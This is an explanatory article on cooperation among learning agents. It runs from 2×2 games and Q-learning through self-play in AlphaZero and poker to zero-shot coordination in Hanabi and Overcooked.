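# Cooperation among learning agents, from pairs to states

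## Games, learning agents and social scales

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world. Its best-known successes come from contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side wins exactly what the other loses. In most dealings between people, firms and states, interests are partly shared and partly opposed. Two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. Two countries both gain from trade but still quarrel over tariffs. Anyone who wants learning programs to behave well in such situations, or wants to use them as models of people and governments, has to ask how much of what researchers learned from contests still applies when the players can gain together. Results about two agents also may not hold for a group, a market or a set of countries.

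Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) gave the subject its present framing in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They argued that problems of cooperation between people, between organisations and between states have enough in common for one field to study them together. Their two leading examples are near the ends of that range: self-driving cars that share the road with other drivers, and governments that prepare too little for pandemics although all would gain from shared disease surveillance and pooled supplies. These may not be the same problem at different sizes, and judging whether they are requires some vocabulary.

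### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner observes its situation (the *state*), chooses an action, receives a number (the *reward*) and enters a new state. It chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*. A policy can be a table with an entry for every state or a large neural network, and it can assign probabilities to actions instead of fixing one. The learner tries to maximize its expected total reward over time, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now.

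Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two ways of improving a policy. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly: the algorithm makes actions that led to high totals more probable and the others less so. Value-based methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s, and then pick the action with the highest estimate. The standard example is Q-learning, which corrects the estimate after every step:

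Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is (1 − 0.1) × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.17. Over many steps, later rewards come to affect the estimates for the earlier actions that made them possible.

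Q-learning provably converges to the true values when there are finitely many states and actions and α follows a suitable schedule. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of an action's results in a given state never change. A second learner breaks this assumption. For example, two programs might meet repeatedly in a corridor, where each must learn to keep left or right. The first finds its partner on the left most of the time and comes to favour left. Meanwhile the partner, because of its own early experience, has been shifting to the right. The corridor hasn't changed, but the first program's estimates are out of date, and correcting them will make the partner's estimates out of date too. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

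One approach is to let every agent learn as though it were alone. This takes little computation, but Du and colleagues report that it reduces performance. Another is to learn a value for every combination of the agents' actions. This soon becomes unmanageable, because ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations in every state.

### Zero-sum, common-interest and mixed-motive games

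A *game*, in the technical sense, is any situation in which a player's payoff depends on the other players' actions as well as its own. The smallest interesting games have two players with two actions each, and a 2×2 table of payoffs fully specifies each one. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, the textbook case, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ.

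| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs must add up to a constant, which need not be zero, as the essay *Zero sum is a misnomer* points out. The essay also warns against the common mistake of treating money or goods as payoffs, which measure how much an outcome matters to a player. Theft only moves wealth, but it need not be zero-sum, because a stolen inhaler may be worth a few coins to the thief while its owner could die without it.

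In a *common-interest game*, whatever is better for one player is better for all. *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation* (Bruns and Kimmich, 2021) gives the example of two people who approach each other on a pavement during an epidemic and want to keep their distance. Left and right work equally well, provided both people make the matching choice.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
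|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nobody here has a reason to deceive or exploit anybody, and the two can still collide.

In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, and its clearest version is the *donation game*. Each player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c.

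| | Give | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| **Withhold** | b, −c | 0, 0 |

Dafoe and colleagues present a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 0, which is this game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. Researchers call giving *cooperating* and withholding *defecting*.

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. In the donation game, a player who switches from giving to withholding gains c whatever the other player does. It receives b instead of b − c if the other gives, and 0 instead of −c if the other withholds. Mutual withholding is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off by b − c if both gave.

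Learning from reward does not by itself solve this problem. Suppose a program keeps one running estimate of the reward for each action and has no memory of earlier rounds. If its partner gives with probability p, giving earns pb − c on average and withholding earns pb. Although p may change as the partner learns, withholding always earns c more on average, so two such programs will tend to end up giving nothing.

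A *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect. Bruns and Kimmich note that many writers use the term more loosely, and show how little separates neighbouring games. They start with masks that protect only other people. If wearing one is no burden, each person's choice affects only the other person. If it is a slight burden, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If people instead prefer to wear a mask only when the other does, the game is a *stag hunt*, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one, because anyone who cooperates alone gets the worst result. If each prefers to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, the game is *chicken*, which has two equilibria, each favouring one of the players.

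Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because whatever the two players choose, one of them wants to switch. If players may randomise, there is always at least one equilibrium, and in this game it is for both to show heads half the time.

The type of game also affects what makes learning hard. Du and colleagues explain that when a team shares a single reward, a learner cannot tell from the reward whose action earned it. In a mixed-motive game, each player receives its own reward, which is easier to learn from, but these games tend to have many poor equilibria in which learners can get stuck.

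### How special is pure conflict?

Dafoe and colleagues used the 2×2 games to argue that pure conflict is an exception. If each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, without ties, there are 24 possible rankings for each player and 576 pairs of rankings. Marris, Gemp and colleagues explain in *Visualizing 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) that swapping the names of a player's two actions makes no real difference, which leaves 144 distinct games, or 78 if the two players are also interchangeable. Dafoe and colleagues work with the 144 and find some common interest in the overwhelming majority. Every ranking has exactly one reverse, so the players are wholly opposed in 24 of the 576 pairs, or 6 of the 144 games. Their rankings are identical in another 6 games, and the remaining 132 have mixed motives.

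*TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on the same 144 games, reports that 108 have one equilibrium in fixed choices, 18 have two and 18 have none. The prisoner's dilemma is one of the 108, and its equilibrium leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated, so a game is not necessarily solved once its players have settled down.

The count gives every type of game the same weight, but people may meet some types far more often than others. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is rare in life too, but they don't measure it. Their argument about a third player seems stronger. When three parties are present, two of them can nearly always gain by working together, if only against the third. Even two players who rank the outcomes in opposite order may be able to agree if one can pay the other. Suppose outcome A is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and outcome B is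 worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob. Ann can offer Bob 2 to accept A, and both then do better than under B.

The same paper includes a small citation study meant to show that machine learning had focused disproportionately on conflict. The researchers used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into conflict, mixed motives and common interest, then looked at which of them each field cited. Work on conflict received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

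The researchers acknowledge that the keywords are a rough proxy. A paper may mention chess only in passing, or study bargaining without using any word on the list. Even if the keywords are taken at face value, most multi-agent citations in machine learning went to papers that they did not mark as conflict. The study supports the comparative claim that in 2020 machine learning leaned towards conflict several times as heavily as economics did. Part of the reason is that computers can solve two-player zero-sum games efficiently.

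### What might carry over

In a *Nature* commentary the following year, Dafoe, the computer scientist Kate Larson and four others argued that skill in contests probably would not bring skill in cooperation. If they are right, the focus on contests matters. The Cheriton School of Computer Science (2021), in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature*, reports that they do not expect other lines of AI research to produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect. This is a prediction, and it does not distinguish between the several things that might or might not carry over.

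*Transfer of method* means that an algorithm developed for one kind of game works in another. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of counterfactual regret minimisation, a procedure developed in poker research that shifts play towards the actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. Other researchers later used it to improve performance in mixed-motive games. They reused the algorithm but not the poker-playing agent, and the new agents learned afresh from the new game's rewards.

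*Transfer of behaviour* means that an agent trained in one setting keeps its habits in another, whether or not they suit the new setting. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at intersections to claim their turn. *Self-play*, a common training method, carries this risk because the agent practises only against or alongside copies of itself, which share its habits. The usual check is *cross-play*, which pairs the agent with separately trained partners.

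*Transfer to the world* means that a finding made in a simulation holds for real people, firms or states. For example, economists and lawyers have argued that firms which let learning algorithms set their prices may end up charging cartel prices without communicating with each other. Showing this in a simulated market would not establish that it happens at actual petrol stations, which would require evidence about those stations.

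The customers in the pricing case are *outsiders*, people who are affected by a cooperative arrangement but have no part in it. *Collusion* is cooperation that harms outsiders or defeats a rule meant to keep the parties apart.

### What changes with scale

*Scale* here means the kind and number of parties involved, from two people through groups and firms to states. Several things change with scale, and each affects whether players in the donation game can escape mutual defection.

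The first factor is the number of parties. When one of two players defects, the other can stop giving and hurt only the defector, but in a group that shares its benefits, the same response also hurts everyone who cooperated. Learning also gets harder as the combinations of actions multiply, although Du and colleagues cite an argument that a growing population can sometimes help by pushing learners to explore options they would otherwise never try.

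Repeated meetings matter because they give players future rounds to consider. The donation game has no cooperative equilibrium when it is played once, but it has some when it is played indefinitely and the players care enough about later rounds. Tit-for-tat, a policy in which a player gives in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, can support cooperation.

Anonymity undoes much of this, because nobody can retaliate against a defector they cannot recognise. Reputation systems such as eBay's ratings partly solve this by letting traders use a stranger's record with others to decide whether to trust them, but these systems work only where it is hard to abandon an identity.

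Enforcement can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the row player could bind itself to give if and only if the column player gives. The column player would then get b − c for giving and 0 for withholding, so it would give. Courts make such promises possible between citizens and between firms. States mostly lack this kind of enforcement, and Dafoe and colleagues note that governments in a pandemic are under pressure to break agreements to share supplies. Parties can sometimes build the condition into the promise. Some American states have pledged their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the pledges take effect only once enough other states have made them.

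Finally, a party may itself be a group with divided interests. An agent acts on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation whose goals it is supposed to serve. When the principal is one driver, a single payoff is a tolerable simplification. But a government has ministries, a legislature and voters who want different things, so a model that gives it a single payoff for each outcome leaves out the problem of cooperation within the government.

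Recognition, repeated dealings and enforcement vary separately as the parties get bigger. Two drivers at a junction are anonymous and will probably never meet again, but they are subject to traffic law. The world's states, only about two hundred in number, know one another and deal with one another year after year, but no court can compel them. A result about pairs of agents that depends on recognition and repetition might therefore fit diplomacy better than road traffic, while one that depends on enforceable promises would fit road traffic and fail among states.

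## Chess, Go and poker: why self-play works in two-player zero-sum games

A program can learn chess, Go or two-player poker by practising only against copies of itself and still play well against opponents it has never faced. This depends on a property of two-player zero-sum games that John von Neumann proved in 1928. The property no longer holds if the players can both gain or if there is a third player.

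### What an equilibrium guarantees

In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability p, and the column player knows p. If the column player shows heads, the row player averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the column player shows tails, the row player averages 1 − 2p. The column player will pick whichever is worse for the row player, so p = 0.7 leads to an average loss of 0.4. The row player's best choice is p = 0.5, which averages 0 whatever the column player does. By the same calculation, the column player can hold the row player to an average of 0 by showing heads half the time.

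So the most that the row player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the column player can hold it. The *minimax theorem* extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, as long as the players may randomise:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

Here x and y are the two players' policies, u(x, y) is the row player's expected payoff, and v is the *value* of the game. In equilibrium, the row player's policy guarantees that player an expected payoff of at least v, and the column player's policy limits that payoff to at most v.

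It follows that equilibria are *interchangeable*. Suppose a game has two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and the row player has learned x while the column player has learned y′. The row player gets at least the game's value, v, because x guarantees that against any opponent. It gets at most v, because y′ allows no opponent more. The payoff is therefore exactly v, and neither player can gain by changing policy, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. Two players can each work out an equilibrium policy alone, and the two policies will form an equilibrium together.

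Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player with such a policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns having it. However, another policy may earn more against a particular opponent. Against somebody who always shows heads, the equilibrium policy earns 0 on average, while "always heads" earns 1. In chess or poker, opponents can go wrong in many more ways, so an equilibrium player benefits from their mistakes without having to look for them.

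Self-play suits these games because whatever hurts the learner helps its copy. If the learner has a weakness, the copy is rewarded for finding it, and the learner is then rewarded for fixing it.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned in this way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games. Its training repeats one cycle:

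1. A neural network takes in the board position. It outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. One estimate serves both players, because the opponent's expected result is −v.
2. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good estimates, and moves that it has tried less often. The share of simulations that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π.
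3. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends with a result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖². The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second falls as the network's move probabilities approach those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.

The network learns to immediately predict the moves that the search needed many simulations to find, and these better predictions improve the next search.

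After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game. At chess it won 28 against Stockfish and drew the other 72. At shogi it beat Elmo by 90 to 8 with two draws, and at Go it beat an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 to 40. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same, so the method transferred between games, though all three are two-player and zero-sum. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong.

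Idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. No such proof exists for large programs with neural networks, and they can end up far from one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which trains much as AlphaZero does. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary only on games against it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo failed to detect that the group was about to be captured. The adversary still lost to amateurs, so it had exploited a weakness in KataGo's play without becoming good at Go.

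KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network and 56% against the May 2024 network, which searched far more deeply. Brown and Sandholm suggest a similar reason why people learned to beat programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. An equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, but a program that beats all its earlier versions may still be some way from equilibrium.

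### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The kind of search that works in chess does not work in poker, because players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, its opponents will learn to fold and the bet will earn little.

The method that poker researchers use comes from Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A player's *regret* for an action is how much more it would have earned over all past rounds by choosing that action than by playing as it did. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* keeps a separate account of regret at every decision point, where a decision point covers all the situations that look the same to the player who must act:

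1. Both players start by choosing at random.
2. In each round, the algorithm works out how much better or worse each available action would have done than the player's current policy.
3. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision point if the player were trying to get there. It adds the result to the action's regret.
4. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. Regrets of 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding mean that it raises three times in four and otherwise calls. If no regret is positive, it chooses at random.
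5. The algorithm keeps the average of all the policies that each player has used, and this average is the final product.

The average matters because the current policies may never settle. In matching pennies, a row player that loses by showing heads regrets not showing tails, so it switches to tails. The column player then does better with heads, the row player follows, and the cycle repeats.

Zinkevich and colleagues use a well-known result: if both players' average regret in a zero-sum game is below a small number ε, their average policies are within 2ε of an equilibrium. Let ū be the row player's average payoff across all rounds. Because the row player has little regret, no fixed policy would have earned it more than ū + ε against the column player's average policy. The column player also has little regret, and its payoff is the negative of the row player's, so no fixed column policy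 would have held the row player's average policy below ū − ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching policies. The argument needs the zero-sum assumption because it lets ū describe both players' payoffs.

The upper bound on the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed, has nearly 10¹⁸ states. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands to cut this to about 1.6 × 10¹² and ran two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. In this simplified game, a perfect opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The researchers could not calculate how much an opponent could win in the full game by exploiting the grouping, because it would have taken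 too much computation.

### Two players who gain together

The pavement game is the same except that the players' interests don't conflict. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) use the same payoffs, 1 if the players match and 0 otherwise, and call the two conventions a and b.

Self-play solves this game at once, with each pair settling on a or b and scoring 1. But if half the pairs learn a and half learn b, players from separately trained pairs match only half the time and average 0.5. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable here, because (a, a) and (b, b) are equilibria but (a, b) is not. A player could still choose the policy with the best guarantee, which is to pick a or b with equal probability, but that policy averages exactly 0.5 with any partner.

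The training score doesn't reveal the problem. MacQueen and Wright define a policy's *vulnerability* as its score in training minus its worst score with new players. An equilibrium policy in matching pennies has a vulnerability of 0, while either convention here has a vulnerability of 1, the whole payoff. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues observed such overfitting to training partners in small simulated worlds in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and it got worse as the agents saw less of their surroundings. Programs that work with people face the same problem on a larger scale.

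Regret minimisation gives a much weaker guarantee in games with general payoffs. If every player minimises regret, the record of their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to the distribution. For example, if a traffic light lets each of two drivers go half the time, neither gains by deciding beforehand always to go or always to stop.

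Learning programs can coordinate through their shared history, much as drivers do through a traffic light. A pair in the two-convention game might play *a* in odd rounds and *b* in even ones, and so score 1 every time. Each player's average policy is then to play *a* and *b* with equal probability. Two players who follow this policy independently match only half the time. Averaging therefore loses the coordination, even though in zero-sum poker the average policy is the useful product of training.

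A coarse correlated equilibrium may also be bad for everyone. Two players who always withhold in the donation game have no regret, though both would be better off if both gave. Regret compares a player's action with its alternatives while holding the other player's actions fixed, so it doesn't measure what both would gain by changing together. Brown and Sandholm note that counterfactual regret minimisation provably eliminates any action that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. This stops a poker program from folding an unbeatable hand, but it also eliminates cooperation in a donation game played once.

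### A third player

The guarantee does not extend to three-player games, even when the total payoff is constant. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game between a target and two raiders. Each raider can attack the target or the other raider, and a successful attack transfers β from the victim to the attacker. The target can relax or defend, and defending always gives it a payoff of 0.

Suppose the raiders attack each other, so that their attacks cancel out, while the target relaxes. Everyone gets 0, and this is an equilibrium. If only one raider switched to attacking the target, it would win β from the target but lose β to the other raider, so it has no reason to switch. But if both raiders switch, each wins β and the target loses 2β, even though it kept to its equilibrium policy and would have been safe if it had defended. An equilibrium policy is always safe in a two-player zero-sum game,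 but it can be unsafe when there are three players.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, strategies taken from different equilibria may also fail to form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm give the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any of the infinitely many even spacings is an equilibrium, but if each seller works one out alone, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. There is also no known method that is efficient in general for finding an equilibrium in games with three or more players.

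### Six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm nevertheless used methods from the two-player game to build Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They aimed to beat strong human players rather than to find an equilibrium. Pluribus first computed a rough policy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation and no human data. This took eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144 in rented computing time.

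During play, Pluribus refined this policy by searching a limited number of moves ahead. Beyond that point, the search let every player choose among four strategies: the rough policy itself, or versions of it that favoured folding, calling or raising. A plan that worked only if the opponents never adjusted would therefore do badly. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets revealed less about the hand it had.

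In one experiment, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus. After a statistical correction for luck, the program won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is $4.80 per hand at the stakes used. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and Pluribus won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant by the usual one-sided test. They are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than these players, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

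The rules of poker may explain part of this success, because they forbid collusion. Brown and Sandholm also told the professionals in the five-human games not to collude. In the other experiment, the five copies of Pluribus followed a fixed policy and did not know who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately combine against the human. These conditions ruled out a joint attack like the raiders'. The experiments therefore don't show how Pluribus would fare against an alliance, and alliances are central to games like Diplomacy.

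Folding probably helps too, because it removes players from the hand, and a hand that starts with six players often ends as a contest between two. Poker players also don't need to share a convention with anyone to win.

MacQueen and Wright prove that self-play produces a policy with limited vulnerability when a game is close to a sum of separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players, and its equilibria are close to equilibria in each of those games. With n players, the vulnerability is at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ, where δ measures how far the game's payoffs are from such a sum, and γ measures how much a player could gain by changing its policy in any one of the pairings. The game with the raiders has δ = 0 but a large γ, because each raider could easily gain by changing its policy against the target.

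MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good hold'em players stay in a part of the game where δ and γ are both small. Hold'em is too large to check, so they tested three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. Across 900 training runs, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a limit of about 0.026. When they mixed separately trained policies, the worst losses they found were below this limit by a factor of about 2.5 on average. These opponents had all learned by the same method, so the test does not cover people or a hostile alliance. They then repeated the test on a toy version of Hanabi, a card game in which all the players win or lose together. Self-play policies for that game are highly vulnerable to unfamiliar partners, and both δ and γ were much higher.

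## Working with a stranger: Hanabi, Overcooked and driving

When two people cook together, play on the same side in a card game or pass each other on a road, they mostly want the same outcome. The hard part is guessing what the other person will do. As the two-convention game showed, self-play can produce a program that scores perfectly with a copy of itself and still fails with anyone else. Researchers call cooperation with a partner one has never practised with *zero-shot coordination*. They have studied it mostly in two games, Hanabi and Overcooked, where plain self-play does badly, though it did much better in a large driving study.

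### How private codes arise in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour. Each stack must run from 1 to 5, and each card in a stack is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see every hand but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives one of a limited number of hints. The hint must identify all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. The game ends if the team plays three cards out of order.

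There are too few hints to describe every card, so players need conventions. People might agree, for example, that a hint about a single card means it is safe to play. Programs that train together often develop odder conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses the hint "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card".

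Such a code can start by accident. Early in training, both copies act almost at random. If the receiver happens to play its leftmost card slightly more often after a blue hint than after other hints, the other player earns slightly more by hinting blue when that card is playable. Once the other player does this, the receiver earns more by playing the card after a blue hint. Each change strengthens the other until the code is reliable. A second training run, which starts from different random numbers, may produce a code in which blue means "discard".

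In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with one another. In one case, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

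### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 in training, but two agents trained separately will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do far better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

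*Other-Play* is a training method that leads agents to this choice. It relies on the *symmetries* of a game, which are ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay the same is a symmetry. Self-play looks for the pair of policies, π¹ and π², with the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead looks for

max over π of the average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

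where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, an agent that prefers one of the nine equal levers now has a partner whose preference lands on any of the nine, so it earns 0.11 on average. The lever that pays 0.9 keeps its place under every relabelling and always earns 0.9.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable and can be permuted in 5! = 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). During training, Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code in which blue means "play your leftmost card" then stops working, because the receiver may see blue as any of the five colours. The hint still conveys its literal content, which is that the cards it picks out share a colour.

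The table gives the average scores. "Card prediction" is an extra training task in which an agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

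Other-Play greatly improved cross-play while barely reducing self-play performance. But card prediction alone improved cross-play even more, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they can tell about the cards. Other-Play also fails to remove some codes. One agent learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours doesn't prevent.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They used each deck once with each bot, with different people, so that lucky cards would not favour either bot. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Teams still lost all three lives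 in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot, compared with 85% with the self-play bot. These averages count the points earned before the third life was lost, whereas many later studies score such games as 0.

The self-play bot in this trial had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, but it scored less than half that with people. Agents trained by the same method can therefore work well together and still be poor partners for humans, so cross-play is a useful first check but cannot replace a human trial.

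Other-Play also needs someone to supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard in general. They avoided the problem by training agents in levels. The lowest level acts at random, and each higher level learns to play with the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps Other-Play but has a program learn the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

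### Overcooked and a model of human play

A bad partner in the video game Overcooked gets in the way, rather than misreading a hint as in Hanabi. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the game to study how programs work with people. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both players 20 points. The study's five kitchens are difficult in different ways. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another, neither cook can reach everything needed to finish a soup alone.

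The experiment compared agents trained with one another and agents trained with a model of human play:

1. People recruited online played together, which gave about 16 usable games for each kitchen.
2. The researchers split these games into two halves and trained a network on each half to predict what a person would do next. This kind of imitation is called *behaviour cloning*.
3. One network became a training partner. In most kitchens, the learning agent began in self-play and gradually switched to practising with this human model.
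4. The other network stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained together in a population of three had the same problem. Both kinds struggled even to match the imitation network, while the agent trained with the human model did much better. A clumsy partner limits any team's score, so the researchers also trained an agent directly with the stand-in to see what score was achievable. It scored well above the self-play agents, which means the partner's clumsiness explains only part of their drop in score.

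In the human trial, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. The researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over the population-trained agents remained.

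In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if traffic went only one way round, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. People learned to work around these habits during the game, which probably explains why the gap was smaller with people than with the stand-in.

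Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show why wrong expectations about a partner do more harm than wrong expectations about a chess opponent, whose mistakes only help the program. In their common-interest game, a program chooses a move that earns each player 8 if the partner gives the best reply, but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

The experiment does not show why the human model helped. The agent may have learned how people behave, or it may have benefited from the wider range of situations that the model's erratic play produced. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because agents that should have been more robust for other reasons still did badly. They conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

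### Fictitious Co-Play

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that training with varied partners can do much to prepare an agent to work with people. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play. Each starts from a different random point, so they can arrive at different conventions. The researchers saved each agent before it had learned anything, when it had reached half its final score, and when it was fully trained. They then trained a new agent with all 96 of these saved partners. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

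The less skilled partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups per game with and without them.

| Test partner | All 96 partners | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with 32 skilled agents that followed different conventions was therefore not enough. An agent that had only worked with experts could do very little with a beginner, such as a person new to the game. Once the training partners included less skilled agents, adding partners with different network designs brought no further improvement.

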